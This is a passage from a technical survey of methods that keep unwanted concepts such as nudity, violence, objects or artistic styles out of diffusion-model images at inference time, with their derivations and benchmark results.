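The damage also spreads when the list is long. Bui and colleagues removed all 25 concepts together and tested 75 others. With ESD, a fine-tuning method, the share of recognisable pictures of the others fell from 97 to 72 percent. For unlisted instruments, such as the guitar and the cello, it fell from 99 to 33 percent. These results come from editing weights, and refusal at inference time may do more or less damage. But Park and colleagues found that damage is also greatest for neighbouring terms when a method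 changes only the prompt's encoding, which suggests that damage concentrates on related concepts even when the weights are not edited.

### Boundaries and context

Some pictures are acceptable in one setting but not in another. A photograph of a wound belongs in a nursing textbook but not in a children's game. Ideal refusal excludes a fixed set of pictures, so if the right set depends on the use, no set chosen in advance can be right everywhere. One of Park and colleagues' examples of success is a picture in which CALM put clothes on a statue, which a primary school might welcome but an art historian would call a mistake.

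What counts as unwanted can also change. Park and colleagues acknowledge that definitions of unsafe content vary with culture and policy, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues note that a new meme can make a previously innocent combination offensive. The prompt gives some information about context, but that information may be false, since anyone can add "for a medical textbook" to a request.

What counts as unwanted could depend on who deploys the model. Dong and colleagues suggest that deployers, the organisations that put a model into use, add or delete concepts according to their policies and the law. For example, a medical publisher could leave wounds off its list of unwanted concepts, while a children's service could include them.

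This is a good answer for a product with one main use, but it is less helpful for a general-purpose image service, whose users include both nurses and children. A list that changes often also needs a method that can keep up, and Han, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *GrOCE* that existing methods adapt poorly to changing sets of concepts. Choosing the list also doesn't make the concepts on it easier to separate. A medical publisher that wants surgery but not gore still needs a method that can distinguish them, and Park and colleagues' classifier confused emergency medicine, among other subjects, with unsafe content.

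## Subtracting a concept from the noise prediction

Writing "without a mustache" in the prompt doesn't work, so developers usually enter the unwanted phrase ("mustache") in a separate field. The network makes a noise prediction for this phrase as it would for any prompt, and the sampler subtracts that prediction.

### Negation as division

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, gave this subtraction a meaning in terms of probabilities. Write n for the unwanted concept and p(n | x) for the probability that picture x shows it. Bayes' rule gives

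p(n | x) ∝ p(x | n) / p(x)

A diffusion model can estimate both quantities on the right, by running once with the phrase and once with an empty prompt. To ask for two concepts together, Liu and colleagues multiply p(x) by one such factor for each. To ask for c but not n, they divide by the second factor:

p(x | c, not n) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x) / p(n | x)

The score is the gradient of a log-probability, so multiplication turns into addition and division into subtraction. Each factor contributes the difference between a prediction with its phrase and one without. Leaving out xₜ, which is the same throughout, the noise prediction becomes

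ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · [ε(c) − ε(∅)] − λ · [ε(n) − ε(∅)]

The first two terms are ordinary classifier-free guidance, and the third pushes away from n. The strengths s and λ act as exponents on p(c | x) and p(n | x).

Negative prompting often uses a shortcut, in which the unwanted phrase simply replaces the empty prompt:

ε̂ = ε(n) + s · [ε(c) − ε(n)]

This expands to s · ε(c) − (s − 1) · ε(n), which targets p(x) · p(c | x)ˢ / p(n | x)ˢ⁻¹. It still divides by the probability of n raised to a fixed power, but the network makes only two predictions per step, as in ordinary guidance.

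The shortcut has its own weakness. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the prompt is short and names the unwanted concept, the two predictions largely cancel out. The result is close to ε(n), the model's ordinary prediction for the concept it should avoid. The longer formula does better here. If c and n are the same phrase and s equals λ, the result is ε(∅), so the model draws as if it had no prompt. But if s is 7.5 and λ is 5, the model still draws the concept, with a guidance strength of 2.5.

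Negation also needs to be paired with a concept the image should contain. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models*, used the same idea with an older type of image generator and found that negation by itself produced chaotic textures, which contain no mustache but don't depict anything else either. The factor p(x) should keep the result plausible, but it can't always outweigh the division.

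### What division gets wrong

Suppose a model produces three pictures equally often, and their chances of showing a mustache are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. The middle one might have a dark shadow on the upper lip. The right rule multiplies each picture's probability by 1 − p(n | x), the chance that it does not show the concept. When every p(n | x) is either 0 or 1, this is the ideal refusal defined earlier.

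| Chance of a mustache | Original share | Dividing by the chance | Multiplying by one minus the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 97% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 33% | 1% | 0.7% |

Both rules remove the obvious mustache. Division also removes nearly all of the doubtful picture and gives its share to the first one. Adding a fourth picture whose chance is 0.0001 makes the problem worse. Division would give it 99 percent of the total, even though the first picture is practically just as clean-shaven. If the chance is exactly zero, the weight is infinite, and Koulischer and colleagues warn that the result may not be a probability distribution.

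Lowering the strength helps only partly. With an exponent of 0.5, the three shares become about 81, 11 and 8 percent, so the distortion shrinks but the obvious mustache comes back. With a single fixed strength, reducing one error increases the other.

The same flaw appears in the gradient of log p(n | x), which tends to be steep where the concept is unlikely and flat where it is nearly certain. Negative prompting therefore pushes hardest on pictures that are already safe and very little on those that most need changing. Koulischer and colleagues demonstrate this with well-separated bell curves in one and two dimensions, but caution that the problem may be milder for real pictures, whose probabilities follow a more complex pattern. Still, when they gave Stable Diffusion a prompt for a medieval feast and the irrelevant negative prompt "kids playing football", all the people disappeared from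 one of the pictures, probably because of the word "kids".

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues had already made the push conditional in 2022. Safe Latent Diffusion makes a third prediction, for a phrase describing unsafe content, and places the subtraction inside the guidance term:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · [ε(c) − ε(∅) − μ · (ε(n) − ε(∅))]

Here μ is a separate number for each value in the latent. It is zero wherever ε(c) − ε(n) reaches a threshold, and positive wherever the difference is below it. The reasoning is that if the prompt and the unsafe phrase lead to similar predictions at some location, the picture is probably developing unsafe content there. Where μ is positive, it depends on the size of the difference multiplied by a constant. Later accounts disagree about its limits. Koulischer and colleagues give μ a maximum of 1 before the overall strength is applied, while Zhang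 and colleagues give it a minimum of 1.

A warm-up period delays the push until after the first steps, so that it acts mainly while the content of the picture is forming. Momentum carries part of the earlier corrections into later steps, so the push continues for a while even if the difference rises above the threshold.

Because μ varies across the picture, the method can remove a detail in one place and leave the rest alone. Koulischer and colleagues suggest that this is why it did so well at gentle settings in their tests on small photographs. With a low threshold, it gave better FID than the competing methods, but the forbidden class still made up about 3 percent of the pictures, down from 10 percent. With a high threshold, the method becomes ordinary negative prompting.

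On FLUX, a newer model, the method is a weaker defence than an ordinary negative prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested both on the I2P prompts. At the method's strongest official setting, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 605 to 362, while the negative prompt reduced it to 163. Searching beyond the recommended settings brought the number down to 218, but the pictures were blurred and had visible artefacts.

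### Scaling the push by the odds

Safe Latent Diffusion decides when to push by a rule of thumb. Koulischer and colleagues derive the answer from the right rule instead, and call the result Dynamic Negative Guidance. The target is p(x) · [1 − p(n | x)]. Writing p for p(n | x), the gradient of the second factor's logarithm is

∇ log(1 − p) = −∇p / (1 − p) = −[p / (1 − p)] · ∇ log p

The last gradient is the familiar difference between the score with the phrase and the score without it. In noise predictions, with λ₀ as an overall strength,

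ε̂ = ε(∅) − λ₀ · [p / (1 − p)] · [ε(n) − ε(∅)]

This is negative prompting with one extra factor, the odds that the picture shows the concept. The odds are about 0.01 when p is 0.01, 1 when p is 0.5, and 9 when p is 0.9. The push therefore almost vanishes for pictures unlikely to show the concept and grows as the concept becomes more likely. When there is a prompt to follow, ε(c) replaces ε(∅).

*Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rule also holds exactly at every noise level. For a noisy picture, p is an average over all the clean pictures it might have come from, and one minus an average equals the average of one minus each value. Division doesn't work this way, because the average of several values' reciprocals is usually not the reciprocal of the values' average. So even with perfect predictions, dividing at each noise level would not lead exactly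 to the divided distribution.

The remaining difficulty is that a diffusion model doesn't output p. Koulischer and colleagues estimate it during generation by treating each step as a small piece of evidence. They start from a low guess, such as 0.01. After each step, they compare the new unfinished picture with two expected positions: μₙ, where the prediction for the unwanted concept would have put it on average, and μ₀, where the ordinary prediction would have. With σ² for the variance of the fresh noise,

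log p (new) = log p (old) − [‖x − μₙ‖² − ‖x − μ₀‖²] / (2σ²)

If the picture landed closer to μₙ, the estimate p rises. For example, when the first squared distance is smaller by 2σ², p grows by a factor of about 2.7, from 0.01 to 0.027. A picture unrelated to the concept usually lands much further from μₙ, because a model trained only on cats, for instance, is very bad at removing noise from a truck. As a result, p can fall far more quickly than it rises.

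In practice, a "temperature" multiplies the evidence, usually by about 0.2, to damp random fluctuations in the estimate. A small offset raises p when the two predictions are similar, and fixed limits keep p away from 0 and 1. The calculation also chooses each push using the value of p from the previous step, an approximation that becomes exact only as the number of steps approaches infinity.

### Tests of Dynamic Negative Guidance

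Koulischer and colleagues tested the derivation on a case that can be checked exactly, removing one bell curve from a one-dimensional mixture. With the exact value of p, the odds rule gave the same distribution as guidance towards the remaining curves, while negative prompting at the same strength did not. They also ran the step-by-step estimate on 100,000 samples, and its averages closely followed the exact probabilities.

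They then removed single classes from two small image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs in ten classes). One model trained on everything supplied ε(∅), and another trained only on the forbidden class supplied ε(n). The ideal result has none of the forbidden class and equal shares of the other nine. The researchers measured the KL divergence from that mix, as well as FID over 10,240 pictures. They tested four classes from each collection, and at settings that left very few forbidden pictures, Dynamic Negative Guidance beat both negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion on all eight.

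Its mix of classes was still uneven. After zeros were removed from MNIST, ones and sevens appeared too often, while twos and fives, which look more like zeros, appeared too rarely. This matches the pattern in weight editing, where concepts closest to the target degrade most.

There is much less evidence on text prompts. Koulischer and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2 on five prompts that tend to produce objects they don't mention, such as eggs in a picture of a British breakfast. For each prompt they tried a related negative phrase ("egg, sausage") and an unrelated one ("the view of a skyline"), and averaged the results over 32 pictures. A good method should change the picture only when the phrase is related. Their score is the guided picture's CLIP similarity to the unguided one when the phrase is unrelated, minus the same similarity when it is related.

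Dynamic Negative Guidance averaged 0.052, compared with 0.007 for negative prompting, and scored higher on all five prompts. However, the researchers adjusted the settings for each prompt and did not measure whether the eggs were gone. The test supports the claim that the push switches itself off when it is irrelevant, which is useful, but it provides little evidence that the method removes concepts reliably. Users also lose some control, because a higher starting strength does not always change the picture more.

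### Concept Removal Guidance

One of Choi and colleagues' two objections to the odds is that a small error in the estimate of p can multiply the push by eleven. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, the odds rise from 9 to 99. Implementations therefore have to limit p artificially.

Their other objection is that free text offers no list of alternatives to "nudity", whereas in CIFAR10 "not a cat" means one of nine other classes. With free text, the estimated p tends to stay too low for the push to have much effect. Choi and colleagues saw this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. At a temperature of 0.5, attacks with the MMA-Diffusion prompts still succeeded 72.8 percent of the time against Dynamic Negative Guidance, and making λ₀ ten times larger raised the rate to 87.6 percent. A temperature of 2 lowered it to 7.9 percent, but high temperatures often left harmless pictures blurred or oversaturated.

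The second objection weakens the estimate more than the formula. Borderline cases aside, a picture either shows nudity or doesn't, even if no one can list the alternatives. But a network that outputs noise predictions may estimate the probability of nudity poorly. Choi and colleagues also tested their own version of the method, which approximates the prediction for "prompt and concept together" by adding the separate predictions. They made this change because the original approximation gave little benefit in their experiments.

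#### Estimating how much of the concept is present

Their alternative, Concept Removal Guidance, avoids odds altogether. It starts from the average of log p(n | x) over the pictures that a prompt produces. Up to a constant, this average is the difference between two KL divergences: how far the prompt's pictures are from the model's pictures in general, minus how far they are from pictures of the unwanted concept. For a single step, and up to a weight, it reduces to squared distances between noise predictions:

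presence = ‖ε(c) − ε(∅)‖² − ‖ε(c) − ε(n)‖²

The value is high when the prompt has a strong effect that resembles the unwanted concept. The full estimate adds the evidence from earlier steps to a term for the current step, weighted by a constant k. This term represents the finished picture that the current prediction implies. The method needs no separate classifier, unlike methods that steer sampling with one.

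The estimate tracks NudeNet's scores fairly well on pictures from adversarial and ordinary prompts. But its derivation assumes a perfectly trained model and a simple bell-curve approximation, and Choi and colleagues describe it as a surrogate signal.

#### The smallest sufficient correction

The sampler then looks for the prediction closest to ε(c) whose presence is no higher than a threshold τ. With Δ for ε(n) − ε(∅), the presence is a linear function of the prediction:

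presence = 2 · ε(c) · Δ + ‖ε(∅)‖² − ‖ε(n)‖²

All acceptable predictions therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary, in what geometry calls a half-space. If ε(c) is already on that side, nothing changes. Otherwise the nearest acceptable point lies straight across the boundary, and the correction is a projection:

ε̂ = ε(c) − w · Δ, with w = (presence − τ) / (k · ‖Δ‖²)

In this last formula, "presence" means the full estimate, including k and the earlier steps.

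In the two-value example from the first section, ε(∅) was (0.4, 0.2) and ε(c) was (0.6, 0.1). Let ε(n) be (0.7, 0.2), so that Δ is (0.3, 0). The squared distance from ε(c) is 0.05 to ε(∅) and 0.02 to ε(n), so the presence is 0.03. With k = 2, a threshold of zero and no earlier steps, w is 0.03 / (2 × 0.09), or one sixth. The corrected prediction is (0.55, 0.1), which is equally far from ε(∅) and ε(n). In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the correction by nearly two, because the minimum correction was not robust enough.

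The push grows in proportion to the excess over the threshold, so it doesn't explode as the odds do. The threshold τ needs tuning for each model. For nudity, it was 30 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 75 on SDXL, a larger model. On Stable Diffusion 3, it was 0, and k was 64 times higher than on the other models.

#### Results

Choi and colleagues tested removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps. They used adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and two other sets, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. The FID column shows how much the pictures for 1,000 ordinary captions differ from the original model's, so a lower figure means the safeguard changed less.

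| Method | Ring-A-Bell (longest prompts) | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 89.5% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strongest) | 68.5% | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 62.6 |
| Negative prompting | 16.8% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 20.0% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.1 |

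Concept Removal Guidance has the lowest attack success rate on three of these four sets and changes ordinary pictures least. Dynamic Negative Guidance does slightly better on the fourth, MMA-Diffusion. Its high FID is partly due to the temperature of 1.5 that Choi and colleagues had to use to make the method effective.

These figures probably overstate the method's performance a little. Choi and colleagues chose the words for the negative prompt by picking those that scored highest on pictures from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, which are also two of the test sets. When they used eight words from the chatbot Grok instead, the attack success rate rose to 5.3 percent on P4D and 27.1 percent on MMA-Diffusion. Dynamic Negative Guidance reached 24.5 and 22.9 percent with the same words, so Concept Removal Guidance still did much better on P4D but fell further behind on MMA-Diffusion. None of the prompts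 in the table were designed to attack Concept Removal Guidance, and the researchers concede that such an attack may succeed.

Violence was harder to remove. On the corresponding long Ring-A-Bell prompts, 97.2 percent of the original pictures counted as violent. Concept Removal Guidance reduced this to 28.0 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for Dynamic Negative Guidance and 74.4 percent for negative prompting.

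To test the removal of artistic style, 30 people tried to match each picture to one of five painters. They recognised Van Gogh in 83.7 percent of the pictures the original model made in his style, and in 25.9 percent after removal. Random guessing would give 20 percent, so little of the style seems to have survived. They identified the other four painters about as often as before (82.0 percent, compared with 80.3). Dynamic Negative Guidance removed almost as much of Van Gogh's style but lowered recognition of the others to 72.4 percent.

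### Carrying subtraction over to flow matching

Differential Vector Erasure, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does the subtraction with velocities. It also addresses the question of what to draw instead, because it measures the unwanted concept against an anchor. For nudity the anchor is "dressed", for a garbage truck it is "truck", and for an artist's style it is simply "a painting". With velocities that point from noise to picture, the method computes

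d = v(anchor) − v(unwanted)

This vector leads from the unwanted concept towards its replacement. The sampler then measures how far the velocity for the user's prompt goes in that direction:

q = v(prompt) · d / ‖d‖

A clearly negative q means the picture is moving towards the unwanted concept. If q is below a threshold τ, the sampler adds γ · (τ − q) units of velocity in the direction of d. Zhang and colleagues use τ = −15 and γ = 3. For example, a velocity with q = −20 gets a correction of 15, which raises q to −5, while a velocity with q = −10 stays as it is.

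On FLUX.1-dev, this lowered the number of exposed body parts for the I2P prompts from 605 to 146. EraseAnything, a method that trains the model to remove concepts, lowered it to 199. On the longest Ring-A-Bell prompts, the attack success rate fell from 95.8 to 9.5 percent. In a test with twelve kinds of object, an image classifier recognised the removed object in 3.3 percent of pictures, down from 88.3 percent. It recognised the other objects in 86.3 percent, almost as often as before.

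The threshold accounts for much of the selectivity. Without it, at a somewhat lower strength, the count of exposed body parts fell to 22, but FID on ordinary captions nearly doubled, from 21.3 to 41.5. Pushing every picture away from nudity reduces nudity but also damages ordinary pictures, as expected from the argument about division.

Zhang and colleagues attribute their method's success to the smooth, nearly straight paths of flow matching, and argue that older approaches fail there. In particular, velocities for different prompts become very similar near the end of generation, so Safe Latent Diffusion's threshold can't distinguish the locations that need correcting. That explanation is plausible for Safe Latent Diffusion, but it doesn't extend to every method that subtracts noise predictions. Choi and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3, also a flow-matching model, with a sampler that adds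 fresh noise. On P4D, the attack success rate fell from 67.5 to 13.9 percent with negative prompting and to 6.0 percent with Concept Removal Guidance.

Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, derive a version of the odds rule for flow matching. Let p⁺ be the distribution to keep and p⁻ the one to avoid. They aim at (1 + α) · p⁺ − α · p⁻, which can be negative in places and so isn't an ordinary distribution. With r for the ratio p⁻/p⁺ at the current point, the velocity is

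v̂ = v⁺ + [αr / ((1 + α) − αr)] · (v⁺ − v⁻)

If p⁺ is the model's usual distribution and α/(1 + α) is the overall share of pictures that show the concept, the factor in brackets equals the odds. A larger α makes the target negative wherever the concept dominates. Liao and colleagues prove that, in theory, paths starting from noise never enter those regions, so a larger α comes closer to hard exclusion than the odds rule does.

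In their test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell fell from 15.2 to 6.3 percent. However, they had trained two small add-ons to supply v⁺ and v⁻, so this result is not evidence that a model can be restricted without training.

### Few steps and no unconditional prediction

Liao and colleagues' guarantee depends on very small steps. With α = 1, the strength of the push is 1 at r = 1, 3 at r = 1.5 and 19 at r = 1.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches 2. Beyond 2, the formula changes sign and would push towards the unwanted concept. An ideal path never goes past 2, but a sampler that takes a few large steps can. Liao and colleagues therefore keep the denominator above a small positive number and can also cap the strength, which somewhat weakens the theoretical guarantee.

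Another difficulty comes from models that have no separate unconditional prediction. Negative prompting, Safe Latent Diffusion and Concept Removal Guidance all need at least two predictions to compare at each step. *SafeCFG* (Pan, Zha and colleagues, 2024) depends even more directly on the unconditional one. It trains a module that replaces this prediction when the prompt is harmful, so that guidance reverses direction and a higher guidance strength makes the picture safer. But some developers train the effect of guidance into the network itself, which then makes a single prediction per step and leaves the module nothing to replace. Such a model can still be run with an empty prompt, but its output may already include guidance and no longer correspond to p(x).

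FLUX.1-dev is a model of this kind. Differential Vector Erasure can restrict it because the method compares two prompted predictions and never uses an empty prompt. This increases the number of predictions per step from one to three and the time per picture from 5.45 to 16.37 seconds. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, which already makes two predictions per step, Concept Removal Guidance adds only one more and increases the time from 3.20 to 4.80 seconds.

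Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to save time. Computing the direction d in advance from two sample prompts brought the time back to 5.49 seconds, but the count of exposed body parts rose from 146 to 226 and picture quality fell. Correcting only the first 8 of the 28 steps took 8.56 seconds and gave a count of 212, with little loss of quality.

Most of the useful correction thus seems to happen early, which is awkward for faster models. The same share of a four-step run is about one step, so most of the correction would have to happen in that step. Methods that gather evidence during the run, such as Dynamic Negative Guidance, would have to choose that correction before they had gathered any.

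## Removing a concept from the prompt's encoding and the network's activations

Subtracting noise predictions acts only on the network's output. Other methods intervene earlier, by changing the vectors that the text encoder produces or the activations that the network computes from them.

### Independent and dependent negation

Dong and colleagues went inside the network because they thought that subtracting noise predictions relies on a false assumption. They call that approach independent concept negation and write it with the formula from the previous section, where c is the prompt and n the unwanted concept:

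p(x | c, not n) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x) / p(n | x)

In their view, this holds only if c and n are independent, which "Mickey Mouse" and "Disney characters" are not. For the general case they propose dependent concept negation:

p(x | c, not n) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x) / p(n | c, x)

The only change is that the denominator now also depends on the prompt. Bayes' rule supports part of this. It gives p(x) · p(c | x) · p(not n | c, x), where the last factor equals 1 − p(n | c, x). Instead of that factor, the formula still divides by p(n | c, x), which favours pictures already free of the concept far too strongly.

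The new denominator doesn't help with the example that motivated it either. If every picture of Mickey Mouse shows a Disney character, p(n | c, x) is 1 for all of them, and dividing by 1 changes nothing. The correct factor would be 0 for every picture, so the model would have none left to generate.

A method that followed the dependent formula would subtract ε(c, n) − ε(c), which requires a noise prediction for the prompt and the unwanted concept together. Dong and colleagues built ProtoRe, which instead subtracts features inside the attention layers. They do not derive this step from the formula, so the case for ProtoRe depends on its test results.

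### ProtoRe

Before generation, ProtoRe builds a prototype, an encoding that represents the unwanted concept. Dong and colleagues collect prompts from social media that express the concept, encode them with CLIP, and group the encodings with K-means, a standard clustering method. They use the centre of the cluster as the prototype. For a simple object, they encode only its name, and for several concepts they encode the names joined by commas or "and".

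During generation, ProtoRe uses the prototype to retrieve matching features from the unfinished picture. In the cross-attention layers, it keeps the queries Q, which come from the picture, but computes a second set of keys K̂ and values V̂ from the prototype:

Â = softmax(QK̂ᵀ / √d) · V̂

This is what the layer would have passed to the picture if the prototype had been the prompt. ProtoRe then subtracts it from the layer's real output, A:

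A\* = A − σ · Â

The step size σ is normally 1. With several unwanted concepts, ProtoRe subtracts one such term for each.

Because the queries come from the picture, ProtoRe doesn't require anyone to identify which word of the prompt, if any, leads to the concept. The drawback is that it subtracts something from every picture. The softmax weights add up to 1 at every location, so Â is generally not zero even where nothing resembles the concept.

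Dong and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1, now an old model, with ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet. They removed one class at a time, generated 500 pictures from the prompt "an image of a [class name]", and counted how many an image classifier recognised.

| Method | Removed class recognised | Other nine classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 83.84% | 83.84% |
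| "Without [class name]" added to the prompt | 82.89% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 52.96% | – |
| Negative prompting | 25.58% | – |
| ESD (fine-tuning) | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| ProtoRe | 9.54% | 74.28% |

The failure with churches (85.2 percent) accounts for most of the 9.54 percent average, since the other nine classes averaged only 1.1 percent. ESD did better on churches (54.2 percent) but worse on each of the other nine.

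Dong and colleagues found that small objects are easier to remove than large ones. They attribute the failure to remove churches to a step size too small for a subject that fills the picture. Raising σ gradually weakened the church in their sample pictures. But size may not fully explain the failure, because garbage trucks also tend to fill a picture, and the classifier recognised none after their removal.

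The damage to other classes also varied. Removing the cassette player left the others at 84.8 percent, but removing the tench, a fish, lowered them to 56.6 percent, below the 66.6 percent that remained when ESD removed the same class.

On the I2P prompts, ProtoRe lowered the share of inappropriate pictures from 0.39 to 0.09, compared with 0.19 for both ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion. It is unclear how much the clustering contributed. Dong and colleagues write in one place that they used the K-means centre for I2P, and in another that they used the description supplied with the benchmark. The ImageNet test used only class names, so it did not involve clustering.

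FID on ordinary captions rose from 14.50 for the unrestricted model to 16.80, so picture quality fell by this measure. The paper nevertheless claims better fidelity than both the unrestricted model and Safe Latent Diffusion. The claim is correct only for Safe Latent Diffusion, whose FID was slightly higher at 16.90.

Starting ProtoRe at the tenth of 50 steps preserved the picture's layout, whereas using it in the first steps removed content but changed the picture's whole appearance.

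Dong and colleagues call their test cases relatively simple because they involve well-defined objects and styles. They expect trouble with prompts about relations between things, such as a person and a horse, where the person might get the horse's features or one of the two might be missing. They show sample pictures but no numerical results for removing several concepts at once, unmentioned concepts, and artists' styles. They also chose everyday concepts over copyrighted characters, so the problem with Mickey Mouse remained open.

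### Why deleting the word is not enough

*Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024) shows why deleting a word's vector from the encoded prompt fails to keep the concept out of the picture. The CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion turns every prompt into 77 vectors. The first marks the start, the next ones correspond to the prompt's tokens, and the rest are end-of-text symbols used as padding.

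Given the prompt "a man without glasses", the model still draws glasses unless the vector for "glasses" and all the padding vectors are both set to zero. This often changes other parts of the picture too. The padding vectors evidently carry the meaning of the whole prompt, and they are so similar to one another that about eight independent directions are enough to reproduce nearly the same picture.

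Li, van de Weijer and colleagues stack the vector for the unwanted word, such as "glasses", and all the padding vectors into one matrix. They then apply singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into independent patterns and gives each a strength σ. They replace each σ with σ · e^(−σ), which reduces a strength of 5 to about 0.03 but a strength of 0.1 only to 0.09, so the patterns that the vectors share most strongly almost vanish. During generation, they also adjust the encoding to weaken the unwanted word's attention map and preserve those of the other words.

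This requires someone to identify the unwanted word in the prompt. It suits a user who wants a portrait without glasses, but it is of little use to a provider who cannot predict how people will phrase their requests.

### SAFREE

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, find the relevant tokens automatically. The provider supplies a list of phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "sexual acts" and "pornography" for nudity. The encoded phrases become the columns of a matrix C, and all the combinations of these columns form the unsafe subspace. The matrix

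P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects any vector v onto this subspace, so (I − P)v is the part of v that lies outside it.

To detect unsafe tokens, SAFREE leaves out each token of the prompt in turn, averages the vectors of the rest, and measures how far the average lies from the unsafe subspace. If the distance grows when a token is left out, that token was pulling the prompt towards the subspace. SAFREE flags a token if the distance measured without it is more than 1 percent above the mean of the other tokens' distances. For example, if the distances were 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.2, SAFREE would flag the fourth token, because its limit is 5.05.

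This test compares the tokens of one prompt with each other rather than with a fixed standard of safety. It may flag a word in a harmless prompt merely because that word is closer to the subspace than the other words are. It might also miss a prompt that spreads an unsafe meaning evenly over many tokens.

SAFREE then replaces the vector v of each flagged token with

P′(I − P)v

Here (I − P) removes the unsafe part, and P′ projects the result onto the subspace spanned by the prompt's averaged vectors. The second projection should keep the vector within the range of the original prompt, but it can also bring back a little of the unsafe part because the two subspaces are not generally at right angles.

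The number of steps that use the altered encoding depends on how much the projection changed the prompt:

number of steps = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(original, projected))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the cosine is 1 when the two encodings point the same way. The formula gives 5 steps for a prompt that the projection hardly changes and 9 for the largest possible change, so the timing varies only within a narrow range. The remaining steps use the original encoding.

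The last component compares the network's internal features under the two encodings. It scales down broad, low-frequency patterns that are stronger with the altered encoding. This is meant to prevent over-smoothed pictures.

Detection seems to matter more than projection for blocking attacks. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the flagged tokens with blanks, 51.2 percent of the MMA-Diffusion attacks succeeded, compared with 59.7 percent when they projected the tokens instead. Projection preserved ordinary pictures slightly better, with an FID of 36.5 against 37.6.

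Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, argue that methods of this kind transfer poorly to the T5 encoder used in newer models, because its vectors depend more on the whole sentence. Results on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses T5 alongside CLIP, are mixed. SAFREE lowered the success rate of P4D attacks from 71.5 to 27.1 percent, but that of Ring-A-Bell attacks only from 64.6 to 43.0 percent.

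### Steering activations

Activation steering changes what the network computes from the prompt without changing the prompt's encoding. Researchers first used it on language models, where adding a fixed vector to the internal activations can change the content or tone of the output. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the outputs of the cross-attention layers.

The method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept, such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man". It uses 50 pairs for a concrete concept such as the cartoon dog Snoopy and 210 for an abstract one such as nudity. The model generates a picture from each prompt, and the method records the output of every cross-attention layer at every step, averaged over all locations. Subtracting the average without the concept from the average with it gives a direction for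 each layer and step.

Let s be this direction, scaled to length 1, and let a be the layer's output at one location of a new picture. The product ⟨s, a⟩ measures how far a extends in the direction of the concept. CASteer replaces a with

a′ = a − β · max(⟨s, a⟩, 0) · s

The maximum leaves the output unchanged at locations where it points away from the concept. For example, if s = (1, 0) and a = (3, 4), their dot product is 3. With β = 1, the result is (0, 4), which no longer contains any of the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2, which gives (−3, 4), a vector of the same length as the original that points away from the concept. An output that was already (−3, 4) would not change.

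For Snoopy, the product was high at the locations that became Snoopy and low throughout pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary dog. This is an advantage over ProtoRe, which subtracts features everywhere.

With the correction, NudeNet found 7 exposed body parts in the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the I2P prompts, down from 646. Without the maximum in the formula, the count fell only to 12, so restricting the correction to positive values did not weaken it. FID on ordinary captions was slightly better than the unmodified model's (13.02 against 14.04).

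Broader restrictions were less successful. Removing a single direction averaged over all seven I2P categories reduced the share of inappropriate pictures only from 48.9 to 25.6 percent. After Van Gogh's style was removed, the language model GPT-4o identified it in 25 percent of the pictures, down from 95 percent, but GPT-4o's accuracy on four other famous artists also fell, from 95 to 86 percent.

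This kind of steering can sometimes be converted into a weight edit. Without the maximum, the correction is a multiplication by the matrix I − βssᵀ. If the direction s is the same at every step, a developer can multiply this matrix into the layer's weights in advance, and the model then runs at its original speed.

### Concepts that share a direction

A direction computed from the unwanted concept alone may also contain features of concepts that should stay. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that using CASteer to remove Sonic, a video game character, turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. The product ⟨s, a⟩ triggered a correction on 65 percent of the activations from Snoopy pictures and failed to trigger one on 21 percent of those from Sonic pictures.

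RASteer therefore starts with a list of concepts to retain and computes a direction for each in the same way. These directions span a retain subspace, and singular value decomposition provides a matrix U whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 covering that subspace. For the unwanted direction f, the overlap is

o = ‖Uᵀf‖²

which is 0 if f has nothing in common with the retained concepts and 1 if f lies entirely within their subspace. RASteer removes part of what they share,

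d = f − (1 − o) · UUᵀf

scales d to length 1, and uses it in place of s in CASteer's formula.

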